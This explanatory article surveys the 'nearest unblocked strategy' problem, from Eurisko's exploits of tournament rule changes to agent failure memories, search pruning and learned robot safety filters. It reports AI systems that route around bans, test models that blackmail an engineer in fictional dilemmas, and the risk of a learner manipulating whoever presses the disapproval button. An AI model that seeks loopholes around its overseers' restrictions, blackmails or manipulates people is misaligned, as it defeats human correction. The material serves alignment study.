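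| Policy | Calls finished per hour | Problems solved per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A. Hang up after a minute | 60 | 1 |
| B. Transfer every caller to another department | 55 | 2 |
| C. Refer every caller to the website | 50 | 4 |
| D. Read out the most common solution | 40 | 6 |
| E. Share the customer's screen and fix the problem | 15 | 13 |
| F. Talk the customer through the repair | 12 | 10 |

The program picks policy A. If the company bans A, the program picks B, and further bans move it to C and then D. After the fourth ban it picks E, which happens to be the best policy for customers. If the company had instead penalized each of the first four policies by 20 points, the program would still have picked A.

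Four bans are enough here only because the table is short. Suppose a software upgrade lets the helpline play a recorded message, which finishes 48 calls an hour and solves three problems. None of the bans covers recordings, so the program switches from E to the recording, and customers are worse off than under D.

If the program counted solved problems instead, it would pick E from the start. Banning E would move it to F, which really is the next best policy in the table. A ban could still leave the company worse off, but it would not lead the program to a policy that only looks good.

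### What the argument assumes

Arbital gives three conditions under which the problem is likely to recur.

A program looks for a substitute for a banned strategy only if it is searching for whatever meets some criterion, usually by comparing the consequences of its options. A program that follows a fixed procedure, such as reading the same script to every caller, does not look for a replacement when someone deletes a line. Arbital notes that people sometimes look for substitutes too. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often adopt a variant that barely complies with the new law.

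The options must also be too numerous and varied for anyone to list all the relevant neighbours of X. Chemicals that affect the brain meet this condition, because nobody can check them all. Tic-tac-toe does not meet it. Anyone who wants to stop a program from playing in the centre can check the other eight squares and confirm that none is equivalent, since the centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, each corner on three and each edge square on two.

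Finally, the program's goal must fail to capture everything people want. Chess has far too many positions to list, but its rules define checkmate exactly. If a programmer bans a strong move, a good chess program looks for another winning move, and the resulting win is just as valid. Logic solvers also have an exact goal, and their learned clauses exclude no solutions.

An exact goal does not help if the program is bad at pursuing it. Arbital describes a hypothetical early chess program that keeps throwing away its queen on the right-hand edge of the board. If its programmers forbid this, it may throw the queen away on the left-hand edge instead, because the ban does not correct the faulty evaluation behind the mistake.

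Developers may not build a powerful system that meets all three conditions. In a discussion below the Arbital article, a commenter addressed as Paul agreed that maximising a goal while ruling out bad solutions with improvised penalties "looks totally doomed". He therefore expected other designs, since sensible developers would not spend their time repairing a plainly unworkable one. The person who replied suggested that the real disagreement might be about whether advanced systems will pick the maximum of anything over a rich set of options. Paul had in mind systems that choose actions a person would approve of. The respondent predicted that these would also do some maximising, once someone specified them in detail.

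### Eurisko and the changing rules

In the early 1980s, people changed the rules of a war-game tournament to stop a program's strategies. Douglas Lenat wrote the program, Eurisko, at Stanford University. In the game, Traveller, each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of futuristic warships. Lenat explains in *Nature of Heuristics III* that each ship had about 50 parameters and a fleet could include up to 100 different ships, so no program could test every design. Eurisko simulated battles between fleets, worked out general rules from the results and used them to restrict the designs it tried next.

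Most human players entered about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank five. After four exchanges it had 46 ships left and the enemy had one.

Eurisko won the tournament, and the organisers changed the rules. Lenat describes several designs that prompted changes:

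| Design | Change for 1982 |
|---|---|
| A tiny ship, too agile to hit, that could hold the line while the rest of the fleet made repairs | No repairs to damaged ships |
| Fighters that could reach the battle without a carrier | Such fighters became illegal |
| Warships that doubled as fuel tenders and swapped places with damaged ships | Swapping places took longer |

Lenat reports that the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One loophole involved a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility. Eurisko won again in 1982.

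The Eurisko case supports part of the Arbital argument. The rules were complicated, the organisers could not foresee how their changes would interact, and a program that searched widely found new gaps. But the new fleet as a whole was very different from the old one. According to Lenat, most of the 1981 ships were slow and heavily armoured, while most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armour. Eurisko did carry over some general lessons, including a rule that the best design is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. So a ban can fail even when the closest substitutes are also banned, and an engineer who checks only the options near the banned one may miss the next problem.

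The case also differs from the happiness story in its goal. Lenat wanted to win, and Eurisko's fleets won, so the program's goal matched his. But the organisers disliked the result. They had written rules to represent a battle between plausible fleets, and the rules allowed fleets they considered bizarre.

The organisers were up against Lenat as well as Eurisko. He reviewed the program's results after every 12 hours or so of computing, removed rules that seemed wrong and estimated the credit for the 1981 victory at 60% Lenat and 40% Eurisko. A similar but less extreme fleet came second that year. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft by someone who ran some of the tournaments, treats heavily armoured ships and missiles as a general problem and proposes abolishing repairs and giving every attack on a fighter some chance of success. Human players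 had evidently found some of the same weaknesses in the rules.

Lenat said the final rules for 1982 appeared only a week or so before the tournament, as quoted in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984). But a copy of Housman's draft dated 4 February survives in a computer directory labelled with Lenat's initials, so Lenat may have known five months ahead which changes were likely.

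The organisers eventually stopped relying on rule changes. Lenat told Johnson that they threatened to end the tournaments if Eurisko entered and won in 1983, so Lenat withdrew it.

### Learning what several bans have in common

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, suggested treating bans as examples of what to avoid rather than as a complete list. In Armstrong's example, a cleaning robot rushes about and breaks a white vase. Its owner forbids breaking white vases, and the robot breaks a blue one. The owner could keep adding colours to the ban, but the robot could also infer from the bans' purpose that it should not break vases.

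Even a single ban requires some generalisation. "Don't break white vases" has to cover white vases in every room and every kind of light, though the owner doesn't list these. Armstrong hoped that a system could generalise much further and infer restrictions that bear little resemblance to the original examples. He later worked on the broader problem of extending concepts to new situations. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of deciding whether an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

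In the helpline example, policies A to D all end the call without checking that the problem is solved, and all keep the average call under two minutes. From the four bans, a program could learn to exclude policies with either feature, and either rule would exclude the 75-second recording. But the second rule would allow another failure, playing a two-minute recording, which finishes 30 calls an hour and so scores twice as much as E. It would also forbid resetting a forgotten password in one minute, which solves the customer's problem.

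More varied examples would help. If the company marked the quick password reset as acceptable, the program could rule out the two-minute rule. A preference for simple rules can also help, since "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But the simplest rule is not always the intended one. If a person presses a button to signal disapproval, "avoid whatever makes the person press the button" may be simpler than a description of everything they dislike. Armstrong recognised this danger and left open whether a system could learn enough from patches without learning to manipulate the people who write them.

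Arbital presents a pessimistic view of learning from examples because human concepts are more complicated than they look. "Poisonous" is one word, but the boundary between poisonous and harmless molecules is extremely complicated. A few labeled poisons are unlikely to provide enough information to reconstruct it. This objection is weaker for a language model that has already learned about thousands of poisons from text, because the examples only have to identify a concept the model already has, though it is difficult to make sure they identify the right one.

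What a model learns from a set of examples can depend on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on documents discussing how the model should behave, then trained them further to align them with human intentions. Two models given identical training in the second stage could still adopt different values, depending on the documents they had seen in the first.

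### Training on the test cases

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared training on narrow examples with training on broader ones. Its researchers had found that models sometimes acted badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it then chose a harmful action in three such tests. Their datasets are measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

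| Training examples | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations advising people about their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on cases like the tests improved the test results, especially when the examples gave reasons. But Kutasov and colleagues report that it did not reduce bad behaviour in separate, broader automated audits. They call such training risky because it can hide a problem without removing it. The advice conversations were much less like the tests, but improved the test results as much with about a twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on them also did better in the audits.

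The rate of harmful choices depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing the conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

This experiment bears on Armstrong's proposal because it shows that a model can learn to behave well in one kind of case without learning the general lesson, and that examples with good explanations can teach more of it. It does not demonstrate the nearest unblocked strategy, because it concerns training rather than search. Kutasov and colleagues did not remove an option from a list and observe which one the model picked next, and the bad behaviour in the audits may have been there all along. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and caution that their tests cover only some of the ways a model could cause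 harm.

### Listing what is permitted

Arbital concludes instead from the failure of successive bans that designers should list the kinds of strategy a system may use and exclude everything else. Such a list excludes unforeseen options until someone approves them, whereas a list of bans permits them until someone objects. If the helpline gained the ability to play recordings, for example, it would need approval before using them.

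Listing every permitted action would be impractical, so the system would have to learn categories. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives the example of an AI that makes burritos. If people show it a burrito poisoned with botulinum, it may not learn to avoid ricin, and if they show it both, it may not learn to avoid radioactive iodine. Instead, they could show it many good burritos and have it learn a simple category that includes these and as little else as possible. They wouldn't have to think of each poison, because none of the good burritos contains any.

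The category has to describe the burritos themselves, not the system's camera images of them, because a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a good one.

Arbital also suggests limiting a system to familiar methods. An AI that had to produce smiles might otherwise make huge numbers of microscopic smiley faces. If it had a narrow concept of a smile and could use only familiar ways of causing one, it would have to make real people smile by existing means. Those means include giving people heroin, so Arbital presents the restriction only as one possible component of a safe system. A research agenda by Taylor and co-authors (2016) included "conservative concepts" among its eight topics.

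A permitted list excludes every good option that the people who wrote it did not think of or could not recognise. Suppose the helpline's managers know only about telephone repairs and permit only policy F. Operators solve 10 problems an hour but never try screen sharing, which would let them solve 13. The program with four bans found screen sharing by itself. SafeOpt can miss good settings in the same way, even though its permitted set grows.

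A permitted list can also contain mistakes. If the managers approve both D and F, the program will choose D, because D finishes 40 calls an hour and F finishes only 12, and the number of problems solved will fall from 10 to six. Limiting the options leaves fewer ways for a flawed score to lead to a bad choice, but the program still uses that score to choose among the remaining options.

Learning the permitted category brings back the problem of generalisation. A commenter on Arbital felt "hopeless" about expecting an AI to extend the concept of a burrito to new cases as people intend. The commenter was more optimistic about defining a burrito as anything that a particular checking process would accept, given enough time. An AI that learned to recognise clear-cut burritos could then earn its reward by making only those, without any special method for learning narrow concepts. However, the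 checking process would then have to reject every poisonous burrito.

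## Failure records and pruning in language-model agents, 2023 to 2026

Many agents built on language models now write their own bans, whereas in the alignment debate people wrote the bans and the AI searched for ways around them. At each step, the model reads a *prompt*, a text that contains the task and the results so far, and replies with its next action, such as a click or a command. The easiest way to rule something out is to add a sentence to the prompt.

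Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an early example. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, and the program includes that account in the prompt for the next attempt. The model's weights do not change. Unlike a logic solver's learned clause, the account may be wrong, and the model may repeat the mistake even with the account in its prompt.

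### Taking choices away from the model

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, found that a small language model often repeated its errors even when the prompt reported them. Their agent, XENON, therefore leaves some decisions to ordinary code. In Minecraft, players gather materials and turn them into other items, and XENON has three ways to obtain an item: mining, crafting and smelting. For each item, the program counts how often each action has succeeded and failed. It drops an action when

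failures ≥ successes + margin

where the designers choose the margin. Suppose the margin is 3. Only smelting can produce an iron ingot, so if the agent tries to craft one, it fails three times and the program drops crafting for ingots. An action that has already worked five times survives until its eighth failure. The margin allows for the software that moves the character, which can fail at a perfectly valid action.

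XENON then offers the model only the remaining actions. Lee and colleagues preferred this to listing every past failure because language models use long prompts poorly.

An action can also fail because the agent has the wrong ingredients. In that case smelting fails too, and the program eventually drops all three actions. It then treats its list of ingredients as wrong, copies the ingredients of similar items it has already obtained, and clears the counts so that every action is available again. Like the temporary bans in Dantam and colleagues' robot planner, this rule can remove a valid action only temporarily. XENON, using a model with 7 billion parameters, outperformed agents that used much larger models such as GPT-4, but that comparison covers whole agents, not this rule alone.

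In *SearchOS-V1*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which several agents search the web at once to fill in tables of facts. The agents share a "failure memory" so that one does not repeat a search that another has already exhausted. Each entry gives the type of failure, what the agent tried, advice on what to do instead, and how many times the failure has occurred. Entries cover failures such as unproductive queries, websites the agents could not open, and claims the system rejected. When a failure recurs, the advice not to retry becomes stronger, but an agent can still ignore it.

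In SearchOS, separate code monitors progress from outside the prompt and applies firmer measures. It treats a search as stalled if a set number of steps pass without filling in more of the table or finding more evidence. The code can then send the agent a correction or stop that branch of the search. A stall does not prove that the branch contains nothing useful, just as a motion planner running out of time does not prove that a movement is impossible.

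A program can also penalise failed strategies instead of banning them. The agent in *DeltaMem* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks up past experiences by their similarity to the current task, and subtracts 0.05 from the similarity score of any that ended in failure. A failed attempt with a similarity of 0.90 therefore ranks below a success at 0.87 but above a success at 0.84. If nothing else in the memory is relevant, the agent can still consult the failure.

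### Agents at a dead end

These methods all depend on the agent noticing that it has failed. LongPuzzleBench, by Zhang and colleagues, tests this with a game called Bolt Unscrew, in which the player removes boards by moving the screws that hold them. Each screw needs a free hole to go into, and there are only a few. A move that does not release a board uses up a hole, and when no holes are left the level is lost. The game does not announce the loss but rejects every further move, and a rejected move looks the same as a click that missed its target.

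The researchers placed GPT-5.6-Sol, which saw screenshots and controlled the mouse, on 24 boards that they had verified as dead ends. It played each board three times, with a different hint each time and a limit of five minutes:

| Hint | Restarted promptly | Returned to a playable board | Solved the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| The board is lost | 22 | 23 | 0 |
| The board is lost, and the name of the restart button | 22 | 22 | 0 |

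Without a hint, the agent blamed its clicks in 16 of the 24 runs, typically writing that a screw had not moved and that it would try another hole. It identified the real cause in seven of the eight runs that recovered. When given one sentence about the state of the board, it restarted in nearly all the other runs. It never restarted on the 12 solvable comparison boards, so it was not restarting indiscriminately.

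The benefit of the hint depended on the model and the game. The researchers repeated the test with three models on six dead ends each. The hint raised the number of recoveries from zero to five for GPT-5.6-Luna, from two to five for Sol, and from five to six for GPT-5.6-Terra. In another game, Nut and Bolt, none of the three models recovered in any of 27 runs, even when the hint mentioned the restart button.

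Restarting did not lead to better play. None of the 153 runs that began at a dead end solved the level, across both games and all three models. Sol received a hint and recovered in 45 of its runs on Bolt Unscrew, but in 34 of these it created another dead end, typically about two minutes later.

### Remembering the failure but not its cause

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether a record of the failure would help. They took 24 games of Bolt Unscrew that Sol had lost, restarted each board and let Sol try again under three conditions: with its memory of the failed attempt deleted, with the full history, and with a summary it had written itself, much as Reflexion does. They then repeated the experiment with all three models on six failures.

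None of the 126 retries solved the level within the five-minute limit. Memory often changed the agent's first move, but 79% of retries reached the same dead end as the original attempt. In the repeat with three models, the agents returned to the original failure in 12 of 18 retries without memory, 16 of 18 with the full history and 15 of 18 with the summary. These differences do not show that memory made agents more likely to repeat the failure, because when the researchers ran 15 of the retries again, eight ended differently.

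The summaries suggest that memory did not help because Sol misidentified the cause of failure. In all 24 summaries it wrote for the first experiment, Sol blamed clicks that had not registered or missing observations. It never mentioned that the free holes had run out or proposed a different plan, and in 15 summaries it told the next attempt to continue with the plan that had just failed. A nogood, by contrast, records the choices that caused a failure, which here would be the moves that filled the holes. Sol did not always have the evidence it needed, because the recorded history often stopped before the final screen, but several histories included earlier screens on which the holes were already full.

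A correct summary might not have been enough either. Agents made 73 moves with one free hole left, and in 55 of them they filled it and lost the level. In 28 of those 55, the agent had written that the move would release a board, so it knew what it needed to do but misjudged whether the move would do it. In a separate experiment across all six games in the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues gave Sol a card explaining the rules. The share of rules it could state correctly rose from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%. None of the retries on Bolt Unscrew began with an accurate account of why the previous attempt had failed, so how much one would help is unknown.

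The memory experiments cover only the three GPT-5.6 models. In the main benchmark, the newer GPT-6-Astra completed 15 of 16 sets of levels, all except the hard levels of Bolt Unscrew. On one of those levels, both Astra and a human player began by filling all four free holes without removing a board. The human changed the opening moves and cleared the level on the third attempt. Astra, which could write and run code in this test, reached the same kind of dead end in each of its first five attempts and cleared the level on the eighth. These are single runs, so they are weak evidence of how humans and Astra differ in general.

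### How a wrong lesson can return

A wrong lesson can do more damage if the agent carries it from one task to the next. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a process that they call *error reproduction*. It could happen as follows in a text game about household chores, where one kind of task is to examine an object under a lamp:

1. The agent writes a wrong rule, that the task is complete once the object is beside the lit lamp.
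2. In later tasks it follows the rule, and the program saves a record of everything it did.
3. The program deletes the rule but keeps the records.
4. The agent looks for lessons in those records, sees itself putting objects beside lamps, and infers the same rule again.

Deleting a nogood from a logic solver is simpler than deleting a failure record from an agent, because the solver can relearn the nogood only by deriving it again from the original problem. An agent's records also contain the effects of its own mistakes.

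Wang and colleagues propose that agents keep the raw records but throw away the lessons. For each new task, their agent finds records of similar tasks and can write fresh guidance from them, which it discards afterwards. They compared this with other kinds of memory on household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and science experiments (ScienceWorld), using the models Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B-it. The agents that kept memories had ten rounds of practice, and the researchers then tested them on new tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the three models:

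| Kind of memory | Chores | Shopping | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a basic agent, ReAct) | 57.5 | 37.5 | 26.9 | 40.6 |
| Reflexion | 77.3 | 47.5 | 33.7 | 52.9 |
| Stored rules | 73.4 | 40.3 | 33.2 | 49.0 |
| Raw records and stored rules | 70.2 | 44.5 | 33.3 | 49.3 |
| Raw records | 74.0 | 48.0 | 38.5 | 53.5 |
| Raw records with temporary guidance | 82.7 | 51.2 | 45.8 | 59.9 |

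Despite the paper's title, agents with stored rules did better on average than the agent with no memory. But they did worse than agents with raw records, and adding rules to the records lowered the average from 53.5% to 49.3%. A more direct test compared agents that wrote guidance for each task and then either stored or discarded it. Discarding it worked better in all four combinations of model and task. Llama-4-Scout solved 54.7% of the chores when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%.

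These results show that storing rules can hurt performance, but they don't establish error reproduction as the cause, because irrelevant rules could also distract the agent. To look for error reproduction, Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower when using it. They then traced which rules the agent had been using when it produced the records from which each later rule was derived. In most of the six settings they checked, rules descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. Task difficulty could also explain this pattern, because an agent fails more often on hard tasks whichever rules it uses, and the rules it learns there are mostly used on other hard tasks.

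The immediate effect of a wrong rule may be small. In a test on 30 everyday computing tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The difference between no rules and wrong rules is about one task.

For each task, the agent with temporary guidance chooses between reading the records directly, drawing on successful attempts, and working out from failed attempts what to avoid. It chose to learn from failures in 14% to 29% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. When Wang and colleagues made Qwen3-Coder-Next use one kind of guidance throughout, guidance from successful attempts was the best single kind on both benchmarks they tested, but letting the agent choose worked better still.

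### Checking a lesson against its source

Another remedy is to store each lesson with the evidence for it. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 355 runs in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. Using a language model to judge the causes, they attributed 52% of the failures to following something in the memory. Most often the lesson was wrong. One real example was the rule about the lit lamp, which the original record contradicted. In other runs the lesson was valid, but the agent misunderstood it, applied it to the wrong kind of task or overlooked a better one.

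Lee and colleagues argue that wrong lessons are hard to avoid because the agent learns only whether a whole attempt succeeded. After a failed attempt with 30 actions, it has to guess which of them mattered. Stallman and Sussman's circuit program avoided this problem by recording a justification for every fact it derived.

WikiTrace links every lesson in an agent's memory to the full record of the attempt it came from. The prompt tells the agent to consult that record if the lesson lacks a necessary detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed attempt. Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links. Of the tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, it failed 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links. When the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of them, so some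 of the failures that seem to come from memory are ordinary variation between runs.

### Discarding options on a predicted failure

Some agents exclude options before any failure has occurred. The model proposes several possible next steps and scores each one, and the program continues only from the highest-scoring steps, so a low score can remove the only route to a solution.

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-CF*, give an example from Game24, a puzzle in which the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The numbers are 4, 7, 8 and 8, and the model scores three possible first steps:

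| First step | Numbers left | Score | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 8 = 12 | 7, 8, 12 | 82 | No |
| 8 ÷ 4 = 2 | 2, 7, 8 | 80 | No |
| 8 ÷ 8 = 1 | 1, 4, 7 | 76 | Yes: 7 − 1 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24 |

A program that keeps the two highest scores discards the only step that works. Qian and colleagues suggest keeping every step whose score is within a certain number of points of the highest. The third step is 6 points behind, so this rule keeps it if that number is 6 or more.

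To find out how often such errors occur, they used 24 routing problems, each asking for the shortest round trip through 50 cities. They computed the best routes exactly, then had the language model Ministral-3-14B score eight possible next cities at various points along those routes. They averaged 16 scores for each city. The best next city was not the nearest one at 87 of these points, which they call conflict frontiers. Keeping only the four highest-scoring cities removed the best one at 64.4% of the conflict frontiers, and keeping six removed it at 39.1%.

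Choosing cities at random would have removed the best one 50% of the time when keeping four and 25% when keeping six, so the scores did worse than chance at these points. At 96 ordinary points, keeping the top four and top six removed the best city 52.1% and 24.0% of the time, about the same as chance. The errors also accumulated, and the best route survived all the conflict frontiers in none of the 24 problems when the program kept four cities and in one when it kept six. Losing the best option here meant a longer route, because any order of cities is a valid round trip, but in Game24 it can mean finding no solution.

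### Why repeated scoring does not fix a bias

Averaging several scores reduces random variation, but it does not help if the model consistently overrates one option. Suppose a good step deserves 70 points and a bad one 60, but the model tends to score the good step 8 points too low and the bad one 8 points too high. Their average scores will then approach 62 and 68. If individual scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10, the good step scores higher about 34% of the time when the model scores each step once. With 16 scores for each, this falls to about 4%, because averaging removes the random variation that sometimes put the good step ahead.

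The routing study found a similar problem. At the conflict frontiers, using 16 scores per city instead of one reduced the average gap between the best city and the top-scoring one from 20.5 to 12.3 points. But the best city's average rank stayed at 5.11 out of eight.

Qian and colleagues analyze pruning when the model's bias on any option can be as large as *L* points in either direction. If the true values of two options differ by 2*L* or less, in some cases no amount of scoring can reveal which is better. Their theoretical rule for safely discarding an option requires a difference of more than 4*L*, which is more than 32 points if the bias can be as large as 8.

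### Choosing the permitted gap

Nobody usually knows how large *L* is, so Qian and colleagues set the permitted gap from experience instead. For each search program and type of task, they do the following:

1. Run the original program, without the new rule, on practice tasks. A task counts if the program meets at least one step that can lead to a solution, and they continue until they have 60 such tasks.
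2. Use a separate checker to identify which steps could have led to a solution.
3. At each decision where such a step was available, find how far the best of these steps was behind the top score. In the Game24 example, this is 6 points.
4. Record the largest of these gaps for each task.
5. Sort the 60 results and use the 58th smallest as the permitted gap.

They use the largest gap because any decision along the way can remove a solution. If each of five decisions had an independent 5% chance of removing it, the search would lose it 23% of the time.

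The procedure is a form of *conformal calibration*, which engineers also use for robot safety filters. Conformal calibration sets a threshold from examples with known answers so that the error rate on new examples of the same kind stays below a chosen level. If a new task resembles the practice tasks, its largest gap is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the 58th of the 60 is at least 58/61, or 95.1%. When the gap is no larger than that, the rule keeps at least one workable step at every decision the original program would have faced.

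Discarding steps changes where the search goes next, so it may reach decisions that the original program would never have met, and the guarantee does not cover these. Even when the rule keeps a workable step, the program may not find the solution within its budget. The gap also needs recalibrating for every new search program, scoring model or type of task. In practice, even after the rule had changed the search, it kept a workable step at every relevant decision in 461 of 473 runs on Game24 and in 494 of 495 on a block-stacking problem.

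### What the pruning saved

Qian and colleagues tested the rule with five search programs on Game24, block stacking and software-tool tasks. They set limits of 100 to 500 language-model requests per task. On average, the rule reduced the number of requests by 6% to 9% and the amount of text the model processed by 7% to 10%, depending on the limit. Average scores rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points, but only the increases at the two lowest limits were clearly distinguishable from chance. On Game24, the success rate fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points.

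Much of the improvement in scores came from one program, ToolTree, which normally keeps a fixed number of steps. Replacing that rule with the permitted gap raised its average score by 4.4 points and cut requests by about 19% in runs that finished within their budget. This is the most direct evidence that a gap works better than a fixed number. On Game24 with the smallest budget, however, ToolTree with the gap solved 3 percentage points fewer puzzles while making 47% fewer requests. Across the other four programs, the average change in score ranged from a gain of 0.3 points at the smallest budget to a loss of 0.9 at the largest.

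A less accurate scoring model allows little safe pruning. When the researchers used Ministral-3-14B to score the block-stacking steps, calibration gave permitted gaps of 82.5 to 90 points on a 100-point scale for four of the five programs. Gaps that wide exclude very little, and the number of requests hardly changed. Lowering the target from 95% to 90% reduced one of these gaps from 82.5 to 10 points. At the largest budget, this cut requests by 22% but lowered the success rate by 7.8 percentage points.

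## Failure regions learned from camera images, 2025 and 2026

The safety margin in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is hard to write as a formula when the failure is not a collision. If a robot arm has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any, the formula would need the position of every sweet, including those hidden inside the bag, and predicting a spill would also require a model of how the bag folds and the sweets slide. If the failure is toppling blocks, the formula can't simply forbid contact, because the robot may have to touch, push and tilt the blocks to do its job.

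But people can tell from a photograph whether sweets are on the table or a block has fallen over, so several research groups have had robots learn the failure set from labeled images.

### Reachability inside a learned model

Nakamura and colleagues built a *latent safety filter*, which applies the reachability equation to images in five steps:

1. An *encoder*, which is a neural network, compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers, the *latent state*. In one simulation it turned colour images of 128 by 128 pixels into 544 numbers.
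2. A second network learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. Together, the two networks form a *world model*.
3. A classifier learns from labeled images to give failures a negative score and everything else a positive one. This score replaces the handwritten safety margin.
4. A reinforcement-learning program practises inside the world model. It learns V, the lowest score the robot will reach if it does its best from now on, and the actions that keep the score as high as possible.
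5. When the robot runs, the filter predicts the latent state that each proposed action leads to. If V there is above a small threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the filter substitutes its own safest action.

The fourth step replaces the usual grid of states, which could never cover 544 dimensions. It also lets the robot learn to avoid spills without spilling anything, although the data for the world model must already include some spills.

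Nakamura and colleagues tested the method on the simulated vehicle that has to steer round an obstacle, because they could calculate its doomed states exactly. The filter used images and the vehicle's heading, and classified 97.6% of states correctly, compared with 98.0% for a filter that received the true position. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter classified states as doomed if only a right turn could prevent a crash. Gaps in the training data can therefore cause the filter to exclude valid solutions.

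### Toppling blocks and spilled sweets

In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. Its controller had learned the task with a penalty for toppling blocks, but still toppled them in 36% of 50 runs. The table compares the latent safety filter with SQRL, an earlier method that estimates the risk of failure and blocks actions above a chosen risk:

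| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

In one recorded sequence, the robot hit the red blocks too hard halfway through. V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The classifier reported a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

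The researchers then tested the filter on a real robot arm handling an open bag of Skittles. They recorded 1,000 sequences of random movements, 150 in which the arm picked up the bag safely, and 150 in which it spilled sweets. To get a controller that would reliably spill sweets, they trained one on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening discreetly sealed. With an open bag, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced that to four, and in three of those only one Skittle fell out. The filter did not hinder a well-trained controller, which dropped one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without it.

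The same filter also prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags and on a black tablecloth, none of which were in its training data. It failed with bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised these as similar bags, but that the world model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

A world model always produces a prediction, even where it has no data. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) uses "hallucination" for output that looks plausible but no longer matches reality. Errors can arise when the model encodes an image, predicts the next latent state or decodes a prediction back into an image, and each stage can amplify errors from the one before.

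*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of a simulated car that must keep out of two regions, one of which it never enters in the training data. The world model predicted that if the car drove into that region, it would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that learns from this prediction will classify driving in as safe.

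Their filter, UNISafe, counts unfamiliar predictions as failures. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures their disagreement, *u*. The margin becomes

min{l(z), κ(ε − u)}

where *l*(*z*) is the classifier's score for the latent state *z*, ε is the highest disagreement the filter tolerates and κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the classifier reports a failure or the disagreement is too high. The reachability calculation then works as before, so the filter also avoids states from which the robot cannot help ending up somewhere unfamiliar.

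A test for unfamiliarity has to check the action as well as the state, because a hallucinated outcome may look ordinary, like the car in its safe place. Seo and colleagues tested this on a failure region that was missing from the training data. One method detected 56% of unsafe states when it checked only latent states and 87% when it checked each latent state together with the action. UNISafe detected 95%.

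The test also has to separate uncertainty that more data could reduce from uncertainty due to chance. If a robot drops a coin and every network gives heads a 50% chance, the networks agree, and more data would not improve their predictions. If one network gives heads a chance near 100% and another gives tails the same, they have not learned what happens. UNISafe counts only the uncertainty shown by this kind of disagreement.

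In a simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The results from 1,000 starting positions show what happens if a filter avoids both kinds:

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Original latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, counting chance as well | 54% | 18% | 28% |

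UNISafe overrode about 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the original filter. On a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 movement sequences that had brought down a Jenga tower, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the original filter did.

UNISafe sets ε by conformal calibration, with only familiar examples available. The calibration therefore limits how often UNISafe flags something familiar as new, but not how often it misses something new.

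### Widening the margin after an error

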